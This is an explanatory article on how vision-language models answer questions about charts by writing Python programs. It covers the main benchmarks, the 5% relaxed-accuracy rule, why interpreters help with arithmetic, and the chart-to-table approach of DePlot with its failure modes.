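# Answering chart questions by writing and running programs: how it works and how it fails

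## Chart questions and what a program-aided answer is

Chart question answering is the task of answering a written question about an image of a chart. The usual tool is a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text. The model can answer immediately, work through the steps in sentences first, or write a short Python program. If it writes a program, an interpreter, the software that runs Python code, executes it and returns the output, and the result is called a program-aided answer. This helps because the interpreter does the arithmetic without mistakes. But the interpreter uses whatever numbers the program contains, so the model must still read them correctly from the image.

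### What the model receives and returns

The input is a picture of a chart and a question, without the data table used to draw the chart. A typical model resizes the picture to a fixed resolution, cuts it into small square patches and turns each patch into a unit of input. Resizing can make small lettering illegible, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *TinyChart*, raised the input resolution of their small chart model from 384 by 384 pixels to 768 by 768. The output is text, often a single number or name.

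Some charts print their values next to the bars or points. On these annotated charts, finding a value mostly means recognising text. On an unannotated chart, the reader has to judge the value from the height of a bar, the angle of a slice or the position of a point against the axis. In *ChartBench*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2023) argued that earlier tests relied so heavily on printed values that a model could pass without understanding the drawing, and they built a test in which 76.2% of the charts are unannotated. In *ChartAgent*, Kaur, Srishankar and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a library of tools for measuring charts. Their system still did worse on unannotated charts, answering 60.81% of those ChartBench questions correctly, compared with 71.39% overall.

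People find this hard too. In *PlotQA* (Methani, Ganguly and colleagues, 2019), annotators answered 5,860 questions about 160 plots and got 80.47% right. Most of their mistakes came from not reading a value precisely enough.

Chart questions require looking up, comparing, calculating and counting, often in combination. PlotQA has examples of each: the price of diesel in Lebanon in 2008, the country with the fewest threatened bird species, the ratio of one year's price to another's, and the number of years in which a price exceeded some level. Many questions also refer to the chart's visual features. One example in *ChartQA* (Masry, Do and colleagues, 2022) is about the value of the rightmost light blue bar. A program that contains only a list of numbers has no information about colour, so the model must work out which number belongs to that bar before it writes any code.

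Masry and colleagues sorted 300 of their human-written questions by kind. Of these, 13.0% were plain look-ups, 10.7% were purely visual, 43.0% were compositional, meaning that they combine at least two operations such as a sum and a difference, and 33.3% were both visual and compositional. About three in four questions therefore involve some calculation or logic, which seems a strong reason to use programs. However, the crowd workers who wrote the questions were told to concentrate on the visual and compositional kinds, so the shares are a weaker guide to what chart readers want to know.

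### One chart, three answers

An invented bar chart shows a country's wind power output in terawatt-hours (TWh), a unit of electrical energy. Its four bars are 40 for 2021, 44 for 2022, 48 for 2023 and 52 for 2024. Two questions about it are "By how much did 2024 exceed 2023?" (4 TWh) and "What is the average?" (46 TWh).

For the program-aided answers, the model begins by writing the values it has read from the image into the code:

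```python
wind = {2021: 40, 2022: 44, 2023: 48, 2024: 52}
```

The three styles of answer then compare as follows.

| Style | By how much did 2024 exceed 2023? | What is the average? |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 4 | 46 |
| Chain of thought | The 2024 bar is 52 and the 2023 bar is 48. 52 − 48 = 4. The answer is 4. | 40 + 44 + 48 + 52 = 184. 184 ÷ 4 = 46. The answer is 46. |
| Program-aided answer | `print(wind[2024] - wind[2023])` outputs 4 | `print(sum(wind.values()) / len(wind))` outputs 46.0 |

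A direct answer includes no written steps, so readers can't see which bars the model used. In a chain of thought, the model writes its steps in ordinary language, including the arithmetic. The 184 in the table is text the model generated, and it could have generated 182 instead. In a program, the model writes the operation and the interpreter computes the total.

One method of this kind is called "program of thoughts". Zhang and colleagues trained TinyChart on 140,584 pairs, each made up of a question and a Python program. Nearly every line of the programs has a comment in plain English, and the programs store the final result in a variable called "Answer".

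### What has to go right

A program-aided answer is right, other than by luck, when four things hold:

- The model reads the values and labels correctly from the chart.
- The program expresses the question, meaning that it picks out the values the question is about and does the right thing with them.
- The program runs to the end.
- The output has the expected form.

Each can fail on the wind chart without the others failing. If the model reads the 2023 bar as 46, a correct program returns 6. If it reads the values correctly but takes "by how much" to mean a percentage, the program returns about 8.3. If it writes `wind["2024"]`, with the year as text, when the dictionary stores years as numbers, Python stops with an error. If it calculates the average but never prints it, the program runs without an error and returns nothing.

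Scoring can allow for some differences in format. Kaur and colleagues had GPT-4o strip units and symbols, convert scales and put numbers into one format before comparing an answer with the reference, so "46.0" and "46 TWh" would both pass. These steps don't correct an answer based on a misread bar. A crash or an empty output at least shows that something went wrong, whereas the 6 and the 8.3 look like valid answers.

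Write $R$ for correct reading, $Q$ for a program that expresses the question, $X$ for successful execution and $F$ for the expected form. The chance of meeting all four conditions is

$$P(R, Q, X, F) = P(R)\;P(Q \mid R)\;P(X \mid R, Q)\;P(F \mid R, Q, X).$$

Each factor is the chance of meeting a condition given that the earlier ones hold. The conditions are not independent, so multiplying their unconditional chances would be a mistake. For example, a dozen tangled lines make a chart's values harder to read and also make it easier to pick the wrong line. With invented chances of 0.90, 0.95, 0.98 and 0.97, the product is about 0.81, so at least one condition fails for almost one answer in five, even though each step is fairly reliable. The product can also never exceed its smallest factor. If the model reads only 60% of charts correctly, the chance of meeting all four conditions is at most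 60%, however good the code is.

Measured accuracy can be higher than this product because a program with a wrong step sometimes still returns the right answer. For the wind chart, a program that subtracts the 2022 value from the 2023 value also returns 4, and one that calculates the median instead of the average also returns 46. A program that leaves out 2021 and averages the other three bars returns 48, which would count as right under the usual scoring rule, which accepts any number within 5% of the reference answer.

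This also happens with real charts. To train one of their models, Masry and colleagues needed to know which values each question was about. They guessed by searching the chart's data for numbers that would produce the known answer. For a question about a difference with the answer 5, they looked for two values 5 apart. When they checked 100 such questions by hand, they found 24% noise. A matching answer is decent evidence that the steps were right, but not proof.

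Whether a misreading stays within the tolerance also depends on the question. Suppose the model reads the 2024 bar as 51 instead of 52, an error of less than 2%. The average becomes 45.75 and still counts as right, but the difference between 2024 and 2023 becomes 3 instead of 4, which is 25% off and counts as wrong. So on an unannotated chart, where every reading is an estimate, "read correctly" can only mean read closely enough for the question.

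### The benchmarks

Researchers compare methods on benchmarks, fixed collections of charts and questions with reference answers. Five come up constantly.

- PlotQA (2019) has 28.9 million questions on 224,377 bar, line and scatter plots. The data are real, from sources such as the World Bank, but software drew the plots and filled in the questions from 74 templates.
- ChartQA (2022) uses real charts from four websites, among them Statista and the Pew Research Center. People wrote the 9,608 questions of its human half. A language model generated the 23,111 questions of its machine half from written summaries of the charts.
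- ChartBench (2023) covers 42 types of chart, most of them unannotated. For most of its tasks the model judges a true claim and a false one about the same chart, and gets credit only if it judges both correctly, which makes lucky guesses rarer.
- ChartX, which Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ChartX & ChartVLM*, introduced, has 18 types of chart on 22 topics. GPT-4 generated the data, and each chart comes with its data table and plotting code. Results refer to a test set of 1,152 samples.
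- CharXiv, from Wang, Xia and colleagues (2024), has 2,323 charts taken from scientific preprints. Descriptive questions ask about basics such as titles and axis labels, and reasoning questions require the model to combine information from across the chart.

Papers often report a plain average of the machine and human halves of ChartQA, which can hide a large gap between them. The test set has 1,250 questions from each half. The best model that Masry and colleagues trained on ChartQA alone in 2022 scored 61.44% on the machine half and 29.60% on the human half, for an average of 45.52%.

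On CharXiv's reasoning questions, GPT-4o led in 2024 with 47.1%, against 80.5% for people. A 2026 leaderboard from the data company Mercor lists OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 94.6% on the original benchmark and 82.7% on Mercor's own extension of it. The 12-point drop may mean that Mercor's questions are harder or that models have become familiar with the public ones. To limit such familiarity, Wang and colleagues released the answers for 1,000 of their charts and kept the rest private.

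Models have more room to improve on specialist charts. Surge AI, another data company, runs a benchmark called Chartography in which professionals ask about survival curves, candlestick charts, wind roses and similar charts. The questions often require estimating unlabelled values. The best model scored 45% when the benchmark came out. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has since reached 71.6% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 71%.

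### Relaxed accuracy

The usual score for chart questions is relaxed accuracy: a number counts as right if it is within 5% of the reference answer, while text has to match exactly. PlotQA introduced the margin in 2019 because Methani and colleagues thought an exact match too strict for decimal values read off a plot. ChartQA adopted it to allow for small errors in extracting data from the image. A September 2026 paper, *Structure-Token Evidence-Anchored Reasoning for Scientific Chart Understanding* (2026), still uses the rule. With $y$ for the reference answer and $\hat{y}$ for the model's, the score is

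$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } |\hat{y} - y| \le 0.05\,|y| \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The paper divides the error by the size of the reference answer. When that answer is 0, it divides by a tiny number instead, so practically any error counts as wrong.

Because the margin is a share of the reference answer, it grows with the size of the number. It allows only 3.8 to 4.2 for the difference of 4 TWh, but about a century either way for a year. If the question is in which year the wind chart peaks, 2021 scores as well as 2024, and so would 1950. The size of a year is unrelated to how hard it is to read or how far apart two bars are, so 5% of it is not a meaningful distance. *EvoChart* (2024), a later benchmark paper, gives a realistic example in which 1995 and 2008 match under the ChartQA rule.

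Later benchmarks have addressed this in different ways. Xu and colleagues kept questions about years and months out of the part of ChartBench that uses the 5% margin. *ChartQAPro* (Masry, Islam and colleagues, 2025), a harder successor to ChartQA, kept the margin but required an exact match for years. The EvoChart rule allows no tolerance for any value printed on the chart and keeps the 5% margin for values that the reader has to estimate. That seems the most sensible of the three, since a model that answers 50 when the bar is labeled 48 has misread plain text, and the ordinary rule counts the answer as correct.

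Papers also differ in whether a language model or ordinary arithmetic applies the margin. Xia and colleagues had GPT-4 grade the ChartX answers and told it to accept errors of up to 5%. Kaur and colleagues found that language models enforce such a threshold inconsistently and can miss small deviations. They used GPT-4o only to clean up the answers and checked the 5% margin with arithmetic.

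## Why running the code helps with arithmetic

A language model writes a sum the way it writes a sentence, by predicting the next piece of text from the text so far, so any digit of a total can be wrong even when the steps before it are right. This weakness led Kaur and colleagues to check the 5% margin with ordinary arithmetic, and it affects every calculation that a model writes out in a chain of thought.

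### Why models slip on sums

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are short strings from a fixed vocabulary. The software that splits text into tokens usually favours strings that are common in the training text, regardless of place value. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026) gives the example of 12345, which may be a single token because it is common, while 12346 is split into 123 and 46. The token 123 stands for 123 hundreds in 12346, but it would stand for 123 thousands in 123456 if that were split into 123 and 456. The model has to work out the token's place value from the digits that follow.

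The way a tokenizer splits numbers can greatly affect arithmetic accuracy. *Tokenization counts* (2024) reports an experiment that added commas to long numbers, which forced the model to group the digits in threes from the right, as people do. Accuracy on arithmetic problems rose from 75.6% to 97.8%, with eight worked examples in the prompt both times. Some newer tokenizers split numbers more regularly than those of early 2024. Gemini 2.5, for instance, reads one digit at a time.

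Even when numbers are split into tokens in a regular way, the order in which a model writes digits makes addition hard. People add from the right and carry as they go, but a model writes its answer from the left. For example, 48,617 + 51,383 is 100,000, but 48,617 + 51,382 is 99,999, so changing the last digit of one number changes every digit of the answer. To write even the first digit correctly here, the model must already have worked out the carries in all the later columns. A long chain of thought gives it room to write out the columns first.

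In *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025) gave eight models calculations on numbers with up to 15 significant digits and told them not to use tools. With minimal reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-5 got 14.2% of multiplications exactly right. With high reasoning it got 97.8%, but it generated about 8,700 tokens per product. For the standard deviation of two to five numbers, the scores were 3.8% and 34.4%, and the high-reasoning attempts averaged nearly 20,000 tokens. Almost every model could pick the largest number from a short list nearly every time, so a model that has read the bars in a chart correctly doesn't need an interpreter to find the tallest.

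Newer models still have trouble with long numbers. In Ni's tests of basic number tasks, including arithmetic and conversion between formats, GPT-5.4 fell from 76.6% on shorter inputs to 40.2% on longer ones, and Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 82.2% to 50.0%. Gemini 3 still scored 85.0% on the longer inputs when it had a large thinking budget, using 21 times the tokens of its minimal setting. On the shorter inputs, the extra thinking lowered its score from 92.5% to 86.4%.

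Chart values have far fewer digits than these numbers, so the results overstate the risk of arithmetic errors on charts. Answers within the 5% margin also count as correct. Kreitner and colleagues also counted how many leading digits were right. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning averaged about eight for a mean, far more than a chart question needs, but only two or three for a standard deviation, which leaves less room for error.

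Small risks add up when a question needs many calculations, because each step builds on earlier ones. If each calculation is right with chance $p$, independently of the others, the chance that all $n$ are right is

$$P(\text{all } n \text{ right}) = p^n.$$

*Program of Thoughts Prompting* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of 50 additions that are each 90% reliable, which leaves less than a 1% chance of a correct result. Today's models do far better than 90% on short additions. But averaging 30 monthly values takes 29 additions and a division, and even at 99% reliability per step, a model gets every step right only about 74% of the time. In Python the same average is one short expression, whether the list has three values or 300. The model still has to copy every value into the list.

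### From question to program to answer

Two research groups published the same basic idea in late 2022. In *PAL* (program-aided language models), Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) started with a prompt containing a few worked examples, usually taken from earlier work on chain of thought. They rewrote each solution as a Python program and left out the final answer, since the interpreter would calculate it. Given a new question, the model followed the pattern and wrote its own program. The interpreter ran the finished program once, and the program's result was the answer.

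The programs in the prompt use names that say what each number is. For a question about someone who buys bagels, the variables have names such as `bagel_cost` and `money_left`. Where it helped, the researchers also put the reasoning into comments, which begin with a hash sign and which Python ignores. PAL works on questions in text, but a program in its style for the invented wind chart could look like this, if the question is by what percentage output grew from 2023 to 2024:

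```python
# Output was 48 TWh in 2023 and 52 TWh in 2024
output_2023 = 48
output_2024 = 52
# Growth is the increase as a share of the 2023 output
increase = output_2024 - output_2023
answer = increase / output_2023 * 100
```

The model never writes 8.33, because Python works it out.

Chen and colleagues' Program of Thoughts works in nearly the same way, with four to eight worked examples. They also tried it with only an instruction to write Python. Without examples, the model sometimes reasoned in the comments, leaving the program little to compute. They fixed this by making the hash sign, which starts a Python comment, slightly less likely as the next token. Their programs could also call SymPy, a Python library that solves equations, so the model only had to state the equation.

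Some questions need a last step in words after the program runs. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a program calculates that two trains meet after 2.05 hours, but the question asks for the time of day. The model receives the program's output and has to convert 2.05 hours after 11 a.m. into 1:03 p.m.

### What the 2022 tests found

Gao and colleagues compared PAL with chain of thought on a single model, OpenAI's Codex, which was trained on large amounts of code. On GSM8K, a test of 1,319 grade-school word problems, PAL solved 72.0% and chain of thought solved 65.6%. The gain is modest, and GSM8K is a poor test of arithmetic because about half the numbers in it are whole numbers from 0 to 8.

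GSM-Hard replaces one number in each GSM8K question with a random number of up to seven digits. Chain-of-thought accuracy fell to 23.1% on these questions, while PAL's fell only to 61.2%. Adding worked examples with large numbers to the prompt barely helped chain of thought, raising its accuracy from 23.3% to 23.8% in that comparison.

Large numbers could have lowered the model's accuracy by causing arithmetic errors or by confusing it about what to do. To find out which, the researchers compared the chains of thought for 25 questions in their original and large-number versions. In 16 of the 25, the written steps were nearly identical, which suggests that the arithmetic was the problem. For example, the large-number version of a question about a rink with 75 bumper cars changes the number of red cars to 9,318,738. The model worked out the numbers of green and blue cars correctly, but when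 it subtracted all three colors from 75, it got −55,828,829 instead of −46,593,607. In another case, the model calculated 95% of a price of about 3.9 million and got a result 0.13% too high, which would be within the error margin allowed for chart questions.

The larger numbers did sometimes cause reasoning errors. In a question about food baskets, the original chain of thought took $2 off each of three baskets. In the large-number version, the model subtracted 18 × 2 instead of 3 × 2, although the number of baskets and the amount taken off each had not changed.

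GSM-Hard also has weaknesses as a test. Some of its questions are unrealistic, such as one about a rink with minus 46 million yellow cars. For most questions, the researchers got the new reference answer by putting the large number into a program that PAL had written for the original question. They used only programs that had answered the original question correctly, and found no mistakes in the 25 they checked by hand. This method slightly favours PAL, because a program that was right by luck would carry its mistake into the reference answer, but the effect is too small to explain a gap of 38 points.

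PAL also beat chain of thought at counting the objects of a given type in a list, scoring 96.7% to 73.0%, which is encouraging for chart questions about how many bars exceed some value. But PAL's lead on GSM8K shrank from 6.4 points to 2.4 when each method generated 40 answers and the most common one was used. Many slips in a chain of thought are random, and voting removes some of them, though it takes 40 times the compute.

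Financial questions are closer to chart questions, since they involve picking values out of tables and then calculating. On FinQA, a set of questions about company reports, Chen and colleagues scored 64.5% with programs and 40.4% with chain of thought, also using Codex. They attributed the size of the gap mainly to numbers in the millions. With GPT-4, the scores were 74.0% and 58.2%. The model received the tables as text, so it could not have misread an image, but the most common remaining error on a similar set of financial questions was still a wrong value in the program.

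### Writing code and running it

A program might help for a reason unrelated to the interpreter. Perhaps writing in Python makes a model more careful. Gao and colleagues tested this by having Codex write the program and then state its result without running it. These are the GSM8K scores:

| What the model did | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Answered directly | 19.7% |
| Wrote a chain of thought | 65.6% |
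| Wrote a program and stated its result itself | 23.2% |
| Wrote a one-line program, which Python ran | 47.8% |
| Wrote a step-by-step program, which Python ran | 72.0% |

Without an interpreter to run the program, the model did barely better than when it answered without any working. This is partly because the program contains no intermediate results. In a chain of thought, the model writes "4 × 50 = 200" and can use the 200 in the next step, but a line such as `total = bags * weight` doesn't state the product, so the model has to do all the arithmetic at once at the end. This puts unexecuted code at a disadvantage in the comparison, but the result does show that most of PAL's score depended on running the program.

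The one-line result shows that the way the program is written also matters. Python evaluates a long expression as reliably as a series of short ones, so the drop from 72.0% to 47.8% must come from the model making more mistakes when it had to plan the whole solution in one expression. Replacing variable names such as `bagel_cost` with single letters also lowered accuracy, from 71.8% to 59.0%, which is below the 63.1% for chain of thought in the same comparison. Adding comments that explained the letters brought it back to 69.0%. Python treats `c` and `bagel_cost` alike, but the model uses the names to keep track of what each number means. Chen and colleagues also found a drop on GSM8K, from 71.6% to 60.2%, when they used letters for names.

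An interpreter is more useful than a calculator because every calculation in a program is already in a form that Python can run. When Chen and colleagues used a calculator to correct the equations in a finished chain of thought, the GSM8K score rose only from 63.1% to 65.4%, compared with 71.6% with programs. They attribute the small gain to the rigid way the correction works, which misses many of the calculations in free text.

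None of this helps a model that can't write working code. With text-davinci-001, an early OpenAI model, chain of thought solved 26.5% of GSM8K and PAL only 8.6%. With its successor, text-davinci-002, PAL did better, solving 65.8% against 46.9% for chain of thought. Small chart models have the same problem, but training can overcome it. TinyChart, for example, improved on calculation questions after learning from ready-made programs.

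### What the interpreter guarantees

Gao and colleagues write that the final answer is "guaranteed to be accurate, given the correctly predicted programmatic steps". This guarantee depends on the program being correct, which requires the right values as well as the right operations.

Even a correct program can occasionally give a wrong result, because Python stores most decimals with about 16 significant digits. For example, it computes the mean of 100 trillion, 0.00001 and minus 100 trillion as 0, because the tiny number is lost in the first addition. Errors like this don't occur with ordinary chart values.

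The four conditions for a right answer make the trade-off clearer. A chain of thought also needs a correct reading $R$, steps that express the question $Q$, and an answer in the expected form $F$. In place of successful execution $X$, it needs every calculation to be right, which we can call $A$. If the two styles are equally good at everything else, a program helps exactly when

$$P(X \mid R, Q) > P(A \mid R, Q).$$

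For Codex on seven-digit numbers, the right-hand side was very low, and running a program helped a great deal. For text-davinci-001, the problem was probably the left-hand side. This is a simplification, because the two styles are not always equally good at $Q$, as the results on names and one-line programs show. But it does identify what has changed since 2022. Models that reason at length before answering have pushed $P(A \mid R, Q)$ close to 1 on short calculations.

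### How much of the gain is left

Among models tested in 2025, running code helped more with long calculations than with short ones. Tang, E and colleagues (2025), in *FinanceReasoning*, compared chain of thought with programs on financial problems and counted an answer as correct only if it was within 0.2% of the reference. On their hard problems, whose solutions average ten operators, programs helped almost every model. GPT-4o gained 18 points, while OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, which reason at length, gained 8 and 2. On the easy problems, which average fewer than two operators, the differences were about a point either way. Tang and colleagues graded difficulty partly by the length of the Python solution, so their hard problems may suit programs particularly well.

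The 2026 results are more mixed. In *TIDE-Bench*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) ran the same models with and without a code tool on three sets of maths problems. On average, the tool slightly lowered scores on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of competition problems, and made little difference on the olympiad-level Omni-MATH. They conclude that code helps only when the model has first turned the problem into a correct procedure. The largest gains come from problems where a program can do something that written reasoning can't, such as trying huge numbers of cases in the combinatorial puzzles of *MathConstraint* (2026). The table shows some of these results, in per cent correct.

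| Problems | Model | Without running code | Running code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance, easy (Tang and colleagues) | GPT-4o | 86.8 | 88.1 |
| | DeepSeek-R1 | 89.8 | 89.2 |
| Finance, hard (Tang and colleagues) | GPT-4o | 65.6 | 83.6 |
| | OpenAI o1 | 81.1 | 89.1 |
| | DeepSeek-R1 | 83.2 | 85.3 |
| GSM8K, harder items (Li and colleagues) | GPT-5 | 94.8 | 94.0 |
| | GPT-5.4 | 94.2 | 94.8 |
| Omni-MATH (Li and colleagues) | GPT-5 | 63.8 | 64.6 |
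| | GPT-5.4 | 68.4 | 60.0 |
| Combinatorial puzzles (*MathConstraint*) | GPT-5.5 | 66.9 | 80.9 |
| | Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 18.5 | 70.5 |

The GSM8K differences are three or four questions out of 500, so they are probably noise. GPT-5.4's drop on Omni-MATH is 42 questions, which is harder to dismiss as noise.

One possible reason for such drops is that a model may cut its reasoning short once it has a tool. *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (April 2026) compares three open models on maths. With tools, Qwen3-30B wrote 31% fewer reasoning tokens and lost 4.13 points. Its coding version wrote 43% fewer and gained 10.47 points, while GPT-OSS-20B gained 3.96 with hardly any change in reasoning length. As in 2022, the model that was best at code gained the most.

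The way a system presents its tools matters too. *AlphaDiana* (2026) reports an October 2026 test in which the Kimi model, running inside a coding agent, got 104 of 120 attempts right on 30 competition problems. After the researchers removed the tool descriptions and related instructions, it got 116 right. However, it solved all 30 problems at least once with the tools and only 29 without them. The change also altered the prompt, so the tools themselves may not explain the lower score.

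A model with a code tool doesn't always use it to calculate. *Teaching Language Models to Think in Code* (2026) describes a common pattern in which a model works out the whole solution in prose and then runs code only to confirm the answer. The interpreter computes nothing new in that case, so a comparison with and without tools can show no gain even if the programs are correct.

Running code also helps small models a lot when they don't reason at length. *Improved Accuracy Scaling with Problem Complexity in LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (November 2026) compares two copies of Qwen3-8B trained on the same 1,353 GSM8K questions, one with prose solutions and the other with Python. The prose copy scored 69% on problems with two operations and 11% on problems with six, while the Python copy scored at least 86% throughout. The prose copy probably did badly because it had learned to write short solutions.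 The ordinary Qwen3-8B scored 92% without any tools on the GSM8K questions that Li and colleagues chose.

Most chart questions resemble the easy financial problems more than the hard ones. They need a few operations on short numbers, and the 5% margin allows small errors. For a strong 2026 model, running code probably adds little accuracy on a question like the wind chart's average. When the question asks for the average of four bars, the result now depends mostly on whether the model has read the bars correctly. Running code should still help when the model is small, when a question needs a standard deviation or a total over dozens of points, or when thousands of reasoning tokens per calculation cost too much.

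## Turning the chart into a table before writing the program

Codex, the model behind most of the 2022 program results, accepts only text, so another model has to turn the chart into text first. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) built such a model, DePlot, in *DEPLOT*. It takes an image of a chart and writes out the data table behind it. A large language model then receives only the table and the question, and answers with a chain of thought or a program. This let researchers use the strongest language models of the time on charts without training them on charts.

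### From image to table to program

For the invented wind chart, DePlot's output would be a few lines of text:

```
Year | Output
2021 | 40
2022 | 44
2023 | 48
2024 | 52
```

DePlot has 282 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, while Codex has roughly 600 times as many. Liu and colleagues built DePlot by further training MatCha, an earlier chart model, on pairs of charts and tables. They used 270,000 charts that they had generated themselves, 224,000 from PlotQA and 22,000 real ones from ChartQA. They sampled equally from the three groups, so each real chart came up about twelve times as often as each chart they had generated. The PlotQA and ChartQA charts all came from the benchmarks' training sets, but these have the same sources and styles as the test sets.

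The second stage needs no training, only a prompt with one worked example. The example is a table of ratings for Democrats, Republicans and independents, followed by five questions with a short Python program for each. Most of the programs copy values from the table into variables with names like `democrats_2012` and then calculate with them. In the program for the question of which group was below 50% in 2013, the reasoning is in the comments, and the only line of code stores the word "Republicans".

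### Scoring a table

Before DePlot, researchers compared tables with a score called relative number set similarity, which checks whether two tables contain similar numbers but ignores where they appear. If a model swaps two values in the wind table, giving 52 for 2021 and 40 for 2024, the table still contains the same four numbers and gets a perfect score. But a program that calculates the growth from 2021 to 2024 would return −12 instead of 12.

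Liu and colleagues proposed relative mapping similarity, or RMS F1, which takes position into account. It treats a table as a collection of entries, each made up of a row label, a column label and a value, such as (2023, Output, 48). The order of the rows and columns doesn't matter. The scoring program pairs the entries of the predicted table with those of the reference table so that their labels match as closely as possible. Each pair then earns a credit between 0 and 1:

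$$s = (1 - d_{\text{label}})(1 - d_{\text{value}}).$$

Here $d_{\text{label}}$ is roughly the share of characters that would have to change to turn one entry's labels into the other's, and $d_{\text{value}}$ is the relative error of the predicted value. A difference above a threshold counts as 1, so the pair earns nothing. Berkane, Wang and Majumder (2026), in *Self-Ensembling Vision-Language Models for Chart Data Extraction*, give the thresholds as 0.5 for labels and 0.1 for values. If $S$ is the total credit, $N$ the number of predicted entries and $M$ the number of reference entries, then

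$$\text{precision} = \frac{S}{N}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{S}{M}, \qquad \text{RMS F1} = \frac{2S}{N+M}.$$

Suppose a model misreads the 2023 bar as 46 and leaves out 2024:

| Reference entry | Predicted value | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| 2021, Output, 40 | 40 | 1 |
| 2022, Output, 44 | 44 | 1 |
| 2023, Output, 48 | 46 | 1 − 2/48 ≈ 0.958 |
| 2024, Output, 52 | none | 0 |

The total credit is 2.958. Precision is 2.958/3, or 0.986, because the three entries the model wrote are nearly right. Recall is 2.958/4, or 0.740, because one of the four entries is missing. RMS F1 is 0.845. The table with the swapped values scores only 0.5, since both misplaced numbers are more than 10% off.

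RMS F1 penalizes small label errors only lightly. If a model writes 2025 instead of 2024, one character in ten of "2024Output" is wrong, and the entry keeps 90% of its credit, but a program that looks up 2024 in that table would find nothing.

To test the new score, RMS F1, six researchers rated 50 predicted tables by hand. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.87 with RMS F1 and 0.46 with the older score. The older score also made weak systems look better than they were. On PlotQA charts, a partly rule-based system called ChartOCR scored 81.0 out of 100 on the older score and 60.1 on RMS F1, while DePlot scored 97.1 and 94.2.

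### The 2022 results

Liu and colleagues compared DePlot with MatCha, which they considered the strongest earlier model and which had been fine-tuned on each benchmark's questions. They paired DePlot with Codex and with FlanPaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter language model. The table shows relaxed accuracy in per cent.

| Method | ChartQA, human | ChartQA, machine | PlotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MatCha | 38.2 | 90.2 | 91.5 |
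| DePlot + FlanPaLM, one chain of thought | 57.8 | 76.7 | 48.1 |
| DePlot + FlanPaLM, vote over 10 chains of thought | 62.2 | 78.8 | 53.9 |
| DePlot + Codex, vote over 10 programs | 61.6 | 91.8 | 64.3 |
| DePlot + both, vote over all 20 answers | 67.6 | 91.0 | 66.6 |

On the human-written questions, the best version of DePlot beat MatCha by 29.4 points with a single worked example. Much of that gain probably came from the size of the language models. MatCha has the same architecture as DePlot, so it had only a tiny fraction of FlanPaLM's parameters for reasoning.

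Programs did no better than chains of thought on the human questions, but they were 13 points ahead on the machine questions. A different model wrote each kind of answer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using programs. Combining the two kinds of answer by voting added more than five points on the human questions, which suggests that they often failed on different questions. Liu and colleagues suggest that plain language suits some steps, such as finding which item has the largest value, and code suits others, such as arithmetic with decimals.

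On PlotQA the order was reversed. MatCha scored 25 points higher, and even beat the human score of 80.5%. Liu and colleagues offer two explanations. First, PlotQA's questions come from a small set of templates, which MatCha had learned from a huge number of examples, while the language models had seen one example table. Second, many PlotQA questions ask about the colour, shape or direction of something in the plot, and DePlot's tables don't include these.

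Two of their other results support the second explanation. DePlot's tables for these charts scored 94.2 on RMS F1, so misread values can account for only a small part of the gap. The combined vote also did worse on the part of PlotQA that is mostly look-ups (62.2%) than on the part that emphasises calculation (71.0%), which would be odd if the questions differed only in how much reasoning they needed.

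### What the table leaves out

One of the paper's examples shows the design working well. The question asks for the difference between the combined shares of Indonesia and Ireland and the share of Mauritania. DePlot's table has all three values, and Codex wrote this program:

```python
indonesia = 2.88
ireland = 2.33
mauritania = 4.15
ans = (indonesia + ireland) - mauritania
```

The output is 1.06, which is correct. FlanPaLM got the same answer with a chain of thought, while MatCha answered 0.07.

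The question in the other example is whether the average of all the bars for "identity theft" is greater than the highest value of the grey bar. The three identity theft bars are 66, 17 and 16, so their average is 33, and the correct answer is yes. But DePlot's table doesn't record which values belong to the grey bars. Codex wrote a comment giving the highest grey value as 79, which can't be right because the grey bars are all below 33. It then ran `ans = 66 > 79` and got "No". The program also used 66, the first identity theft value, instead of the average, an error unrelated to colour. FlanPaLM calculated the average correctly and answered yes, but only by luck, because it took its "grey" value of 26 from the light blue bars.

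A better programmer would have fixed the average but not the colour. Let $T(c)$ be the table for chart $c$, and let $f$ be any program that answers question $q$ from the table alone. If two charts have the same table, then

$$T(c_1) = T(c_2) \;\Rightarrow\; f(T(c_1), q) = f(T(c_2), q).$$

If one copy of the wind chart has the 2022 bar in grey and another has the 2024 bar in grey, both produce the same table, because the table omits colour. A program that uses only the table must return the same value for the grey bar in both charts, but the correct values are 44 and 52. Given only the table, even a better language model could only guess which bar is grey.

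Converting a chart to a table also loses its layout. In another of the paper's examples, the points on a line chart of Belize and Papua New Guinea don't line up with the years printed on the axis. DePlot estimated values for the printed years instead of recording the points. The question is which country has three points in the same place between 2010 and 2014, but in the table neither country has three equal values for those years.

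The missing colour can also hide other mistakes. When asked for the median of the red line on another chart, Codex copied the values of a different line into a comment: 2, 2, 3.5, 0, 4.5, 5.6, 6.6, 6.8 and 0. It then stored 4.5, the middle value of the unsorted list, instead of the median, 3.5. Like the "Republicans" program in the prompt, this one has its reasoning in the comments, so the interpreter calculated nothing.

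A model can also recognize when the table lacks information it needs. In *Union Is Strength!* (2025), Liu, Li and colleagues show Google's Gemini Pro declining to add up two blue bars for this reason, which is better than inventing an answer of 79.

One remedy is to add the missing details to the table, as PromptChart did for colours in 2023. It scored 63.2% on ChartQA's human-written questions, still below DePlot's combined vote. DePlot writes its table without seeing the question, so it can't select details to suit it. Plotting code keeps more of the chart because it usually specifies colours as well as data.

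### How accurate the tables are now

Liu and colleagues had already seen signs that DePlot would struggle with unfamiliar charts. On ten charts from a website outside its training data, it averaged an RMS F1 of 78%. Text next to the chart sometimes distracted it, and it had trouble when arrows connected the labels to the bars or slices.

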